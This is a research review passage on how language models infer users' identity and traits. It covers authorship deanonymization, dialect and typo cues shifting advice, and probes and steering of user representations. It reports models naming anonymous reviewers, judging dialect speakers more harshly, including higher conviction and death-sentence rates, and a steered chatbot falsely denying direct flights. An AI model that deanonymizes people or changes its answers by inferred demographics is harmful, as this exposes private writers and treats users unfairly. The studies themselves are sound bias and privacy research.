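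In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how often models could identify a writer from a single text. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. By contrast, the agents in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* identify people by searching the web and weighing what they find. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, but one of the researchers had access because he had helped run the conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. With thousands of possible reviewers, random guesses would almost never be right.

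The models couldn't have memorised the reviews, so they must have connected them with other text by or about the reviewers in their training data. Fable 5.2's confidence was informative, unlike that of most models in Lee's test. On texts from public sources, it was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more.

### Why prolific authors are easy cases

Desai and colleagues also collected 1,258 new Reddit comments. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them, but it did much better with users who had posted more. It identified 69% of comments by people with over 500 posts and comments in the same forum during the previous year, 13% for people with between 1 and 50, and 2% for people with none. Similarly, it identified every short story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and 4% of stories by writers who had no profile there.

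The researchers found that they could predict who is identifiable by giving a model someone's name and asking how familiar it is on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 3, and for none written by people it rated 0. A model can learn a prolific author's style and usual topics from their public writing, but it can't name someone it has never read about, however distinctive their prose. Most chatbot users are probably much closer to the zero end of this scale than to Piper's.

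Claude's failures in Piper's tests are therefore more relevant to persona conditioning than its successes. Claude couldn't identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names. But when she showed it Discord messages by one such friend, it guessed two of the writer's close friends from the same channel, one of them Piper herself. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their subculture. If she is right, Claude had placed an unknown writer among similar known ones, much as in the popular account. But Claude could also have guessed them from the subject of the messages, and Margolin took the result as a sign that Claude considers Piper first.

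Content certainly accounts for part of the success at naming authors. On public peer reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Desai and colleagues also tested how well a model could name authors from its knowledge of a research field, using 34 new papers on language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each paper and asked it for two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it.

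Style also contributes. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author while keeping the content, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon who had written them. On a separate set of private reviews that the researchers and two colleagues contributed, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 17% to 10%. Guesses about a writer's traits probably also draw on both content and style. Someone who asks about a nursing exam reveals something about their profession, however they phrase the question.

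### What a model can infer and what it will say

All these scores depend on how the researchers ran the models. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the API. The reasoning setting also affected the results. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, it identified 8% of comments at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest.

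A model can also be wrong about which writers it knows. Claude said it didn't know who wrote the blog post *Claude knows who you are*, but named the blogger from their prose. This seems to be an exception, since about 90% of Opus 5.5's correct answers in Desai and colleagues' tests were about writers it had rated as fairly familiar.

In the 2025 essay *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern argues that asking a model to guess gives only a lower bound on what it can infer. Guesses that are correct more often than chance show that the model can extract the information, but a refusal or a wrong guess doesn't show that it can't. The model may have learned in post-training not to speculate about people, it may be unable to put what it has picked up into words, or it may not have been asked about the right trait.

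The reasons a model gives for its guess don't reliably show how it made the guess. Piper found Claude's reasons often nonsensical. For example, it told her that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. Desai and colleagues had Gemini check the factual claims in four models' explanations against Google search results, and it found support for 96% of those it assessed. But a claim can be true without having influenced the guess.

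The lower bound applies only to what a model can infer when asked to. A model that scores high on a guessing test could infer less during an ordinary conversation than its score suggests.

The post *Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, that would deal with some of these problems. Models would pick authors from a list and traits from fixed options. For traits, the test would where possible use the probability the model gives each option, so that a polite refusal couldn't hide an inference. To separate style from content, the test would repeat each item with names masked, formatting standardised or sentences paraphrased. It would separate authors who had never published anything from those the model might have read, and compare the scores with chance, the most common answer, older statistical methods and human guessers. None of it had been built at the time of the post, which invited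 others to help.

### Measuring inference by prediction error

*Language models model us* suggests measuring how much a model's prediction error on a person's text falls after it has read other text by that person. The idea is that a model understands a writer to the extent that it can predict the writer's words. This measure requires no guessing about the writer.

Let t be a text of N tokens and s some other writing by the same person. The model's average error on t, in bits per token, is

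L(t | s) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and the benefit of having read s is L(t) − L(t | s), where L(t) is the error without s. Averaging this over many people, for longer and longer s, would show how quickly a model gets to know a writer.

Suppose a model's error in predicting a short text is 4.0 bits when it sees only that text, and 3.7 bits when it has first read the writer's other work. Some of the 0.3-bit drop may come from a shared subject or format rather than from knowing the author. A fair test would also measure the error when the model has instead read an equally long text by someone else, on the same subject and in the same format. If that text lowers the error to 3.8 bits, only the remaining 0.1 bits is specific to the writer.

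This measure would pick up traits that no questionnaire covers, and a model couldn't refuse to be measured. But it requires access to token probabilities, which developers don't always provide, and it doesn't reveal which traits the model inferred. It would also understate how much a model can infer about famous authors. If the first few sentences of t are enough for the model to identify Gwern as the writer, putting more of Gwern's writing before t won't improve its predictions much.

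In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. Prediction error could therefore distinguish these authors, but each model had trained on an author's books, while a chatbot may have only a few lines of a writer's text.

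Gwern proposes changing a model's internal representation of the author so that it assumes the wrong one, and measuring how much worse it predicts the text. Researchers could then give the model the real author's age, sex or location and see how much of the lost accuracy each fact restores. Gwern expects a few such facts to account for most of the benefit of knowing the author, and tens of thousands of subtler traits to account for the rest.

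## Does the answer change when only the cues about the user change?

A model that can guess a writer's age or native language might still give that writer the same answer as everyone else. To test this, researchers keep the question fixed, vary the cues about who is asking, and compare the answers. Putting a name in front of a message leaves the question intact, but rewriting the message in another dialect or tone may change what it asks.

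### The same sentence in two dialects

Sociolinguists study dialect prejudice by playing listeners recordings in two dialects and asking them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

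The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". If a word is more probable after the tweets than after their translations, the model associates it with the dialect. They never mentioned race in these prompts. They tested 12 models, the newest of which was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results describe older models.

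The five adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. Jobs associated with the dialect tended to have less prestige, although the association accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

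In another experiment, the models judged hypothetical defendants when the only evidence was something the defendant had written or said. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

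These percentages combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in topic as well as dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results. They also tested features of the dialect separately, such as using "finna" for something about to happen or leaving out "is" and "are", and every feature evoked the stereotypes. A general dislike of dialects or of nonstandard English didn't adequately explain the results. Together, these findings are good evidence that the models were reacting to the dialect and not to what the tweets were about.

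But the prompts asked the models to judge a third person, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't ask what sort of person they seem to be. The experiment shows that dialect affects what a model infers about a speaker, but not whether it affects the advice that speaker would get.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this, and on a newer model. Hofmann was one of the senior researchers, but the experiment measured advice to the user instead of traits, jobs and criminal sentences, so it isn't a replication. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and two small open models thousands of questions about symptoms, salaries and legal rights. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. For example, "I have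 had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days".

The researchers chose questions whose right answer shouldn't depend on race. But using the dialect or stating the user's race often led to different outcomes for Black and White users, whereas names and earlier conversations mostly made little or no difference. The direction also varied. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues for race led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A model's reaction to dialect can therefore affect its advice, but these results don't fully match the uniformly negative pattern that Hofmann and colleagues found in older models.

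### Typos, spaces and colourful wording

Gourabathina and colleagues also used messages written by the person who needs the advice. They took about 200 patient messages, some from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions and others from a set of cancer cases that GPT-4 had helped to write. They altered each message in nine ways and asked GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model to answer it. Another model then recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other resource.

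Models often give different answers to the same message when asked twice. The researchers therefore measured how often the advice changed after they altered the message, and subtracted how often it changed when they repeated the message unchanged. The table shows the results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only cases where clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care.

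| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
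| Patient's gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the alterations increased suggestions to manage at home by 7 to 9 percent. That range is closer to how often the advice changed in either direction, while the shift towards managing at home averaged about 5 points.

A simple program added the typos, spaces, capitals and exclamation marks, so the patient's words still meant the same thing. The changes of wording may not have preserved the meaning, because Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset*, a follow-up by largely the same group, gives the instructions it used for this kind of rewriting. The model had to add words such as "maybe", "sort of" and "seem" for uncertain wording, and exclamations such as "wow" and adverbs such as "really" and "very" for colourful wording. These additions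 can change the symptoms described, since "maybe" weakens the evidence of chest pain and a very bad headache is worse than a bad one. Uncertain and colourful wording changed the advice most, and they are also the alterations most likely to have changed the symptoms.

The clinicians in the follow-up offer a partial check on this, since a change in the symptoms should have affected them too, yet their decisions were steadier than the models'. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the clinicians were 36 medical students and because the researchers measured steadiness by mutual information, which is how much knowing the decision on the original case helps predict the decision on the altered one. A model that advises against home care in every case scores zero on this measure, even though its decision never changes. The models in this test almost never recommended managing at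 home and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so their low scores may partly reflect uniform answers rather than unstable ones.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis, using more than 1,300 exam cases written by clinicians. When a model read the case in its original format, accuracy fell by 7.0 points with typos, 8.0 with changed capitalization, 8.7 with extra spaces and 7.7 with the patient's gender swapped. These alterations ought to suggest very different things about the writer. Swapping the gender of a patient whom a clinician describes in the third person suggests nothing about the writer, yet it lowered accuracy about as much as the others. Such similar losses look more like general fragility than different inferences about who was writing. The researchers attribute their results to brittleness and don't claim that any particular alteration reliably pushes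 advice in one direction.

### Stereotyped topics and stated opinions

A user's choice of topics can also act as a cue. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The items in each conversation were either all neutral, such as bread or water, or all stereotypically associated with a particular group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. The researchers then asked three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the same final question.

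When the user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. Indirect questions showed an effect for some groups and models. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian items, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Direct questions alone would not have revealed this effect.

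The final question was always worded the same way, but its meaning partly depended on the conversation. Someone who asks for a story about their own culture is asking the model to infer that culture, and the recent topics are its only evidence. The model could also have carried the topic of food into the story without attributing any ethnicity to the user.

This explanation works less well when the user first stated their gender and then brought up interests stereotypical of another. In answers to indirect questions, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers than it did after neutral topics, so the topics sometimes overrode the gender the user had stated. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

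Karadal and Kekülloğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used political opinions as the cue. They gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They supplied these through custom instructions (a settings box where users describe themselves) or memory (the notes ChatGPT keeps between conversations). They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated opinions.

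When ChatGPT was asked for three ways to improve America, it suggested securing the border to the user whose custom instructions contained Republican opinions, and clean energy and electoral reform to the user whose instructions contained Democratic ones. None of the four opinions in the instructions concerned borders, energy or elections. ChatGPT seems to have moved from the opinions it was given to others that tend to accompany them, much as the popular account predicts. It could equally have been choosing suggestions that such a user would like.

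The rest of the evidence is weaker. For most questions the researchers compared only one answer per condition, and ChatGPT's answers vary even when the condition stays the same. When the same account asked on two different days for news stories from March 2025, it got mostly different stories. The researchers also measured how much vocabulary each pair of answers shared, dividing the number of distinct words that appeared in both answers by the number that appeared in at least one. The two Republican conditions had the lowest average similarity of any pair, 0.23, although they should have resembled each other more than either resembled a Democratic condition if political orientation controlled the answers. Pairs of one Republican and one Democratic condition scored 0.24 or 0.25. The two Democratic conditions scored 0.30, but each was at least as close to the account with no opinions.

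The cues were also explicit. After 20 messages arguing against diversity programmes, ChatGPT still hadn't saved the opinion, so the researchers told it, "Remember that I oppose DEI programs." A stated opinion reveals much more about a user than a misspelling does, and this study can't show how ChatGPT treats a user whose politics it has to guess from their writing.

### Different cues for the same group

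If a model estimates who the user is and answers accordingly, different cues for the same kind of user should change its answers in similar ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It used six kinds of cue to indicate a user's age, gender or race. Four were a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). The other two were earlier conversations with a chatbot, either real or written by a language model.

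The models then gave about 10.5 million answers to 1,666 questions. Some questions were about whether a medical claim was true or who was to blame in a personal dispute, and others were requests for writing on political issues. Many of the rest came from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which studied cues in how real users write instead of adding artificial ones. Doctors had checked that the right answers to its medical questions didn't depend on the user's demographics. Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee. For example, extreme tiredness with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack in women, so the user's gender can affect the right answer to some questions.

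Answers under different cues were highly correlated (0.91 to 0.96). Much of that agreement comes from the questions themselves, since a model can recommend seeing a doctor for chest pain and not for a paper cut whatever the user's name is. The cues had more influence on differences between groups, which the researchers examined for 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 of the 24 when the user's message stated the attribute, in 9 when the cue came from real conversations, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age.

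If a model estimates who the user is, a weak cue should affect its answers less than an explicit statement does. Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of users who say they are in group A and 50% of users who say they are in group B, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose that one name makes group A 60% likely and another makes it 40% likely. Averaging over the two groups, the model should answer yes 56% of the time for the first name and 54% for the second, a gap of 2 points. The results for names fit this pattern, so their smaller effect doesn't by itself count against the idea that the model estimates the user.

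Two cues to the same trait should not have opposite effects, but sometimes they did. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, but stating the user's race reversed this pattern in the questions about blame and in the political writing. Real conversations produced significant differences in 9 cases, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only 2 of them.

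A cue can reverse an effect in this way only if it conveys something besides the group, or if the model infers the wrong group from it. Conversations certainly convey more than the group. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations for each group and didn't control their topics, so an apparent difference between Black and White users might come from the particular conversations used. These results are very hard to explain if the model infers only the user's race, age or gender. They could arise if it also estimates the user's interests, class and politics, but that explanation is much harder to test because it can fit almost any pattern of answers.

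Tonneau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue, and then correlated these shifts. The correlation was about 0.98 between shifts for Black and White users with the same type of cue, but only about 0.66 between shifts for users of the same race with different types of cue. The type of cue, a name or an earlier conversation, therefore mattered more than whether it indicated a Black or a White user. Researchers who compared answers with and without a typically Black name could mistake the effect of adding any name for an effect of race.

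Some of the similarity between the shifts may be an artefact. Each shift is calculated by subtracting the same answers without a cue, so random variation in those answers makes the shifts look alike. If the answers under two cues and the answers without one all varied independently by the same amount, the two shifts would have a correlation of 0.5 even if neither cue had any effect. The average correlation between dialect and the other cues was about the same, at 0.49. Averaging over many names or conversations removes most of the random variation in the answers with a cue, but not in the answers without one, which pushes the correlation towards 1. This artefact can't explain all of the pattern, because names and conversations were both averaged over many examples, yet the shifts from conversations agreed less with those from other cues than the shifts from two lists of names did with each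 other.

### Rude prompts

Tone is another cue to what a user is like, and its effects don't fit a simple story about the implied author. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, describes two studies by Akhil Kumar and Om Dobariya at Penn State, neither peer-reviewed. In 2025 they gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in tones from very polite to very rude. One polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a rude one included "Hey, gofer, figure this out." GPT-4o got 84.8% right with the very rude prompts, four percentage points more than with the very polite ones.

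The question and the possible answers stayed the same, so this experiment held the meaning constant better than most. But a difference of four percentage points on 50 questions is only two questions. A larger study in 2026 tested four models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 570 questions in seven tones. Tone changed the length of the answers by up to 44.3%. Rude and threatening prompts got shorter answers, while polite and flattering ones got longer answers. The differences in accuracy were smaller.

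The people who posted about ChatGPT in 2023 thought it gave better answers to users who seemed intelligent. But calling the model a "gofer" isn't an obvious sign of intelligence, and in text written by people, insults don't usually get careful replies. It is hard to see why accuracy would rise if the model answered as a rude person would, or as someone would answer a rude person. Rude prompts might suggest a demanding boss who gets accurate work out of people, but the same reasoning could have explained lower accuracy. A more modest explanation is that the model treats bluntness as a request to be brief, which would account for the length of the answers without requiring any view of what the user is like.

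### The words or the user

Wording can change an answer without the model inferring anything about the writer, as may have happened when the dementia case was retold in a patient's voice. A typo could do the same by breaking a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, so that a symptom has less effect on the answer. An experimenter who sees only the message and the answer can't tell whether this happened or the model guessed at the patient's schooling. So these experiments show that answers are sensitive to cues, but not that the cues work by leading the model to infer something about the user.

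Gourabathina and colleagues tried to test more directly whether a model's inference about the user affects its answer. They removed signs of gender from patients' messages, had each model guess the patient's gender, and compared its advice to patients it guessed were women with its advice to those it guessed were men. The alterations affected the two groups differently, as we would expect if the guess influenced the advice. But the model had to base its guess on something in the message, perhaps the complaint or how the patient described it, and that could have affected the advice directly.

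Weeber and colleagues, who studied only models' answers, suggest that models don't connect a user's name or conversation to the representation that an explicit statement of identity activates. Neplenbroek and colleagues examined the activations of three models and found something different. They trained probes on introductions in which users stated their age, gender, race or social class, then applied them to conversations in which stereotyped topics were the only cue to identity. For Gemma, the probe identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian items and in 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. In Gemma at least, the topics shifted the activations towards those that a stated identity would produce.

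The researchers may have partly caused the probe's results by adding the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, before each reading. Those words probably lead the model to infer the user's race, whether or not it would have done so while recommending a restaurant.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then changed the models' activations directly, which can separate the effect of the models' beliefs about the user from the effect of the prompt's wording. When a user's topics clashed with their stated identity, steering the models towards the stated identity made their answers mention it more often. With stronger steering, the answers eventually contained only the group's name, so steering may have promoted that name as much as it corrected the models' belief about the user. When the user had stated no identity, the researchers steered towards "no information"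 to remove the stereotype, but the models' answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

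## How is the user represented inside the model?

Most of the evidence for a user model comes from probes like those of Neplenbroek and colleagues, or from tools built on the same idea, so the strength of that evidence depends heavily on what we can conclude from a successful probe.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations contain the user's age group. They collect conversations with users of known ages, run each one through the model, and save the activation h at one layer and one token. They then choose a weight for every coordinate of h so that

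p = σ(θ · h)

comes out near 1 for older users and near 0 for everyone else. Here θ is the list of weights, θ · h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so a probe can fit a small set of conversations by accident. The score that counts is its accuracy on conversations the researchers held back.

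A high score shows that anyone who has θ can recover the user's age from the activations, but the model may not use that information. In a simple hypothetical case, the activations have only two coordinates. The first tracks the subject of the conversation, the second tracks the user's age, and the later layers use only the first. A probe would recover age perfectly from the second coordinate, but changing that coordinate would never change an answer.

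A probe may predict a user's age well even if the model has not inferred it. If a user mentions grandchildren, the activations will probably retain something of that word, because it helps to predict later words. A probe trained on ages will learn that mentions of grandchildren go with older users, but that link could exist only in the probe. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers need to use either steering or ablation (removing a direction from the activations).

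### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chat window with a side panel that shows probes' estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as the conversation goes on. The user can correct these estimates. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now old.

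The researchers had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to write 13,900 synthetic ones, each between an assistant and a specified kind of user. The instruction for a male user asked for a conversation that "reflects this user's gender". They added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, after the user's last message and applied the probe to the final token. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for status.

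Invented users are easy to classify by gender when their author was told to make it show. Accuracy also rose from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up words from the conversation. But the probes read a single token at the end, and information from earlier words takes several layers to reach it, so accuracy would probably rise with depth even if they were.

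The researchers then asked 19 people to use the dashboard while getting advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. A panel that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right more than 80% of the time, because all 19 people had college degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Over whole conversations, the readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

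Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the panel misread a user but the chatbot's answers fit the misreading. In one, a man hadn't mentioned his gender, the panel displayed him as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. A perfect probe of the user model would reproduce the model's mistakes about the user, so the user's true attributes are the wrong standard for judging a probe.

When someone corrected the panel, the software steered the model by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations. In one test, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, then claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's status to low. One participant who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got eight days after changing the same setting. Neither change reflects what a person of modest means would have said, and a factual answer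 about flights shouldn't depend on who is asking.

### Reading the user in words

A probe reads only the attribute its designers chose and labelled. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) describes a decoder that takes activations and answers questions about the user in ordinary language, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder is a copy of the language model with some additional training. The researchers built one for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.1 70B.

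They also changed the standard for a correct reading to the model's revealed belief, which is what the model assumes about the user in its later answers. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model sends them to an office in Tokyo, it has treated them as living in Japan. Another model judges which attribute value, if any, each answer assumes.

To train the decoder, the researchers wrote system prompts that each revealed one of 80 attributes, followed by a question whose answer should depend on that attribute. In one example, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. They kept an example only if the model's answer fitted the attribute, which left about 79,000 examples for the smaller model and 110,000 for the larger. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question. Since the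 question about calories doesn't mention exercise, the decoder could identify the attribute only if the model had carried that information forward from the system prompt.

The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with much subtler cues. For the 8B model, the decoder's reading matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model. The decoder's reading matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. This supports judging readings against the model's own behaviour.

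For the 70B model, the decoder got the user's gender right 47% of the time, while asking the model directly got it right 26% of the time with a free answer and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. The decoder did better than direct questions here, but guessing male or female at random would be right about half the time, so this result doesn't show that the decoder could read much about gender from these conversations.

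Choi and colleagues also found that information can be easy to read from a model's activations but hard to use for steering. They adjusted the activations until the decoder predicted a different attribute, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then checked whether the model's behaviour changed. A decoder that read one middle layer was often as accurate as one that read every layer. But when they steered with the single-layer decoder, its prediction changed while the model's behaviour mostly stayed the same. Steering worked much better with the decoder that read every layer.

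Another check of the decoder used neurons that influence whether the model treats a user as French, Indian or South Korean. Turning up the 14 neurons for France made the model more likely to fill in France as the user's country. The decoder's report changed to match fairly closely, although its training included nothing like this kind of edit.

With both the probes and the decoder, a researcher still has to ask about the right trait. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that removes this requirement. It uses two copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce h from z alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. For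 three Claude models, the descriptions eventually contained enough information to account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Training never rewards the verbalizer for mentioning the user, yet its descriptions mention traits such as gender or occupation when the context allows a guess. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, even before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The cause was faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

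This is an inference about the user that few people would have thought to probe for. But the researchers compared the five conversations by counting how often the descriptions referred to each language. That count can't distinguish "this user is a Russian speaker" from "the reply will be in Russian", and training on the faulty data could have led the model to represent both.

Descriptions can also contain errors. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. A more serious worry is that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might make inferences of its own. If an activation contains traces of vodka and stilted English, the verbalizer might infer "Russian",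 just as a probe might supply the link between grandchildren and age. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

### Belief Self-Distillation

The methods described so far extract a reading and then check separately whether the model uses it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a single representation to do both. Their method uses two identical copies of a language model, a teacher and a student, with frozen weights. The teacher reads a conversation. The student sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, so it needs information from the teacher to answer as the teacher would.

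For each conversation c and attribute a, the researchers first ask the model a question about the user, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", with the options "adversarial" and "harmless". They repeat each question in at least four layouts that vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities. This average, b_a(c), is the model's belief about the attribute, which may be wrong.

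They then take the teacher's activation h_T at the last token of the conversation and compress it with a learned table of numbers A:

v = A h_T

The user vector v has 128 numbers, one thirty-second as many as the activation. A second learned table, B, converts v back to full size, and the researchers add the result to the student's activation at the same layer:

h̃_S = h_S + B v

The student now answers the question, giving probabilities b̂_a(c). Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise the average over conversations and attributes of

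D_KL(b‖b̂) = Σ b log(b / b̂)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as the two differ more. The student can learn about a particular conversation only through the 128 numbers.

Five of the 13 attributes were social or demographic: gender, continent, education, income and politics. The other eight included the user's mood, trust in AI, and intent. The researchers applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 conversations. About 27,000 were real exchanges with chatbots, and 31,000 were prompts from a collection designed to get around models' safety training.

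Compression lost little. Linear probes on the user vector recovered the models' beliefs almost as well as probes on the full activations, with scores of 0.66 to 0.68 compared with 0.70 to 0.72, where random vectors gave 0.32. (The score is macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over an attribute's possible values.)

To change the model's belief about the user from male to female, the researchers computed the average v for conversations where the model represented the user as male, and again for those where it represented the user as female. They then added a multiple of the difference through B. They compared this with the usual method, which uses the difference between averages of the full activations, and with adding random vectors of the same size. They tested 86 belief changes on 50 conversations each. The table shows how often the model's multiple-choice answer changed to the intended one.

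| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage is clear in all three models, although it is much smaller in Qwen, where even a random push often changed the model's belief about the user. Some beliefs were also harder to change than others. Steering nearly always changed the models' beliefs about how much the user trusts AI, but it changed their beliefs about the user's continent only 18% of the time in Qwen and 32% in OLMo.

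These figures need careful reading because the test used the same kind of multiple-choice question as the training. Training selected B for its ability to change those answers, whereas the difference between full activations was not selected this way. When Holmov and colleagues replaced B with a random table, the random table did worse for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama. This confirms that training found an effective place to write the belief, but it doesn't show that the same place controls the model's advice about flights or medicines. For ordinary writing, they mostly give individual examples in which steering changed a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. They also found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on what it infers about the user's intentions.

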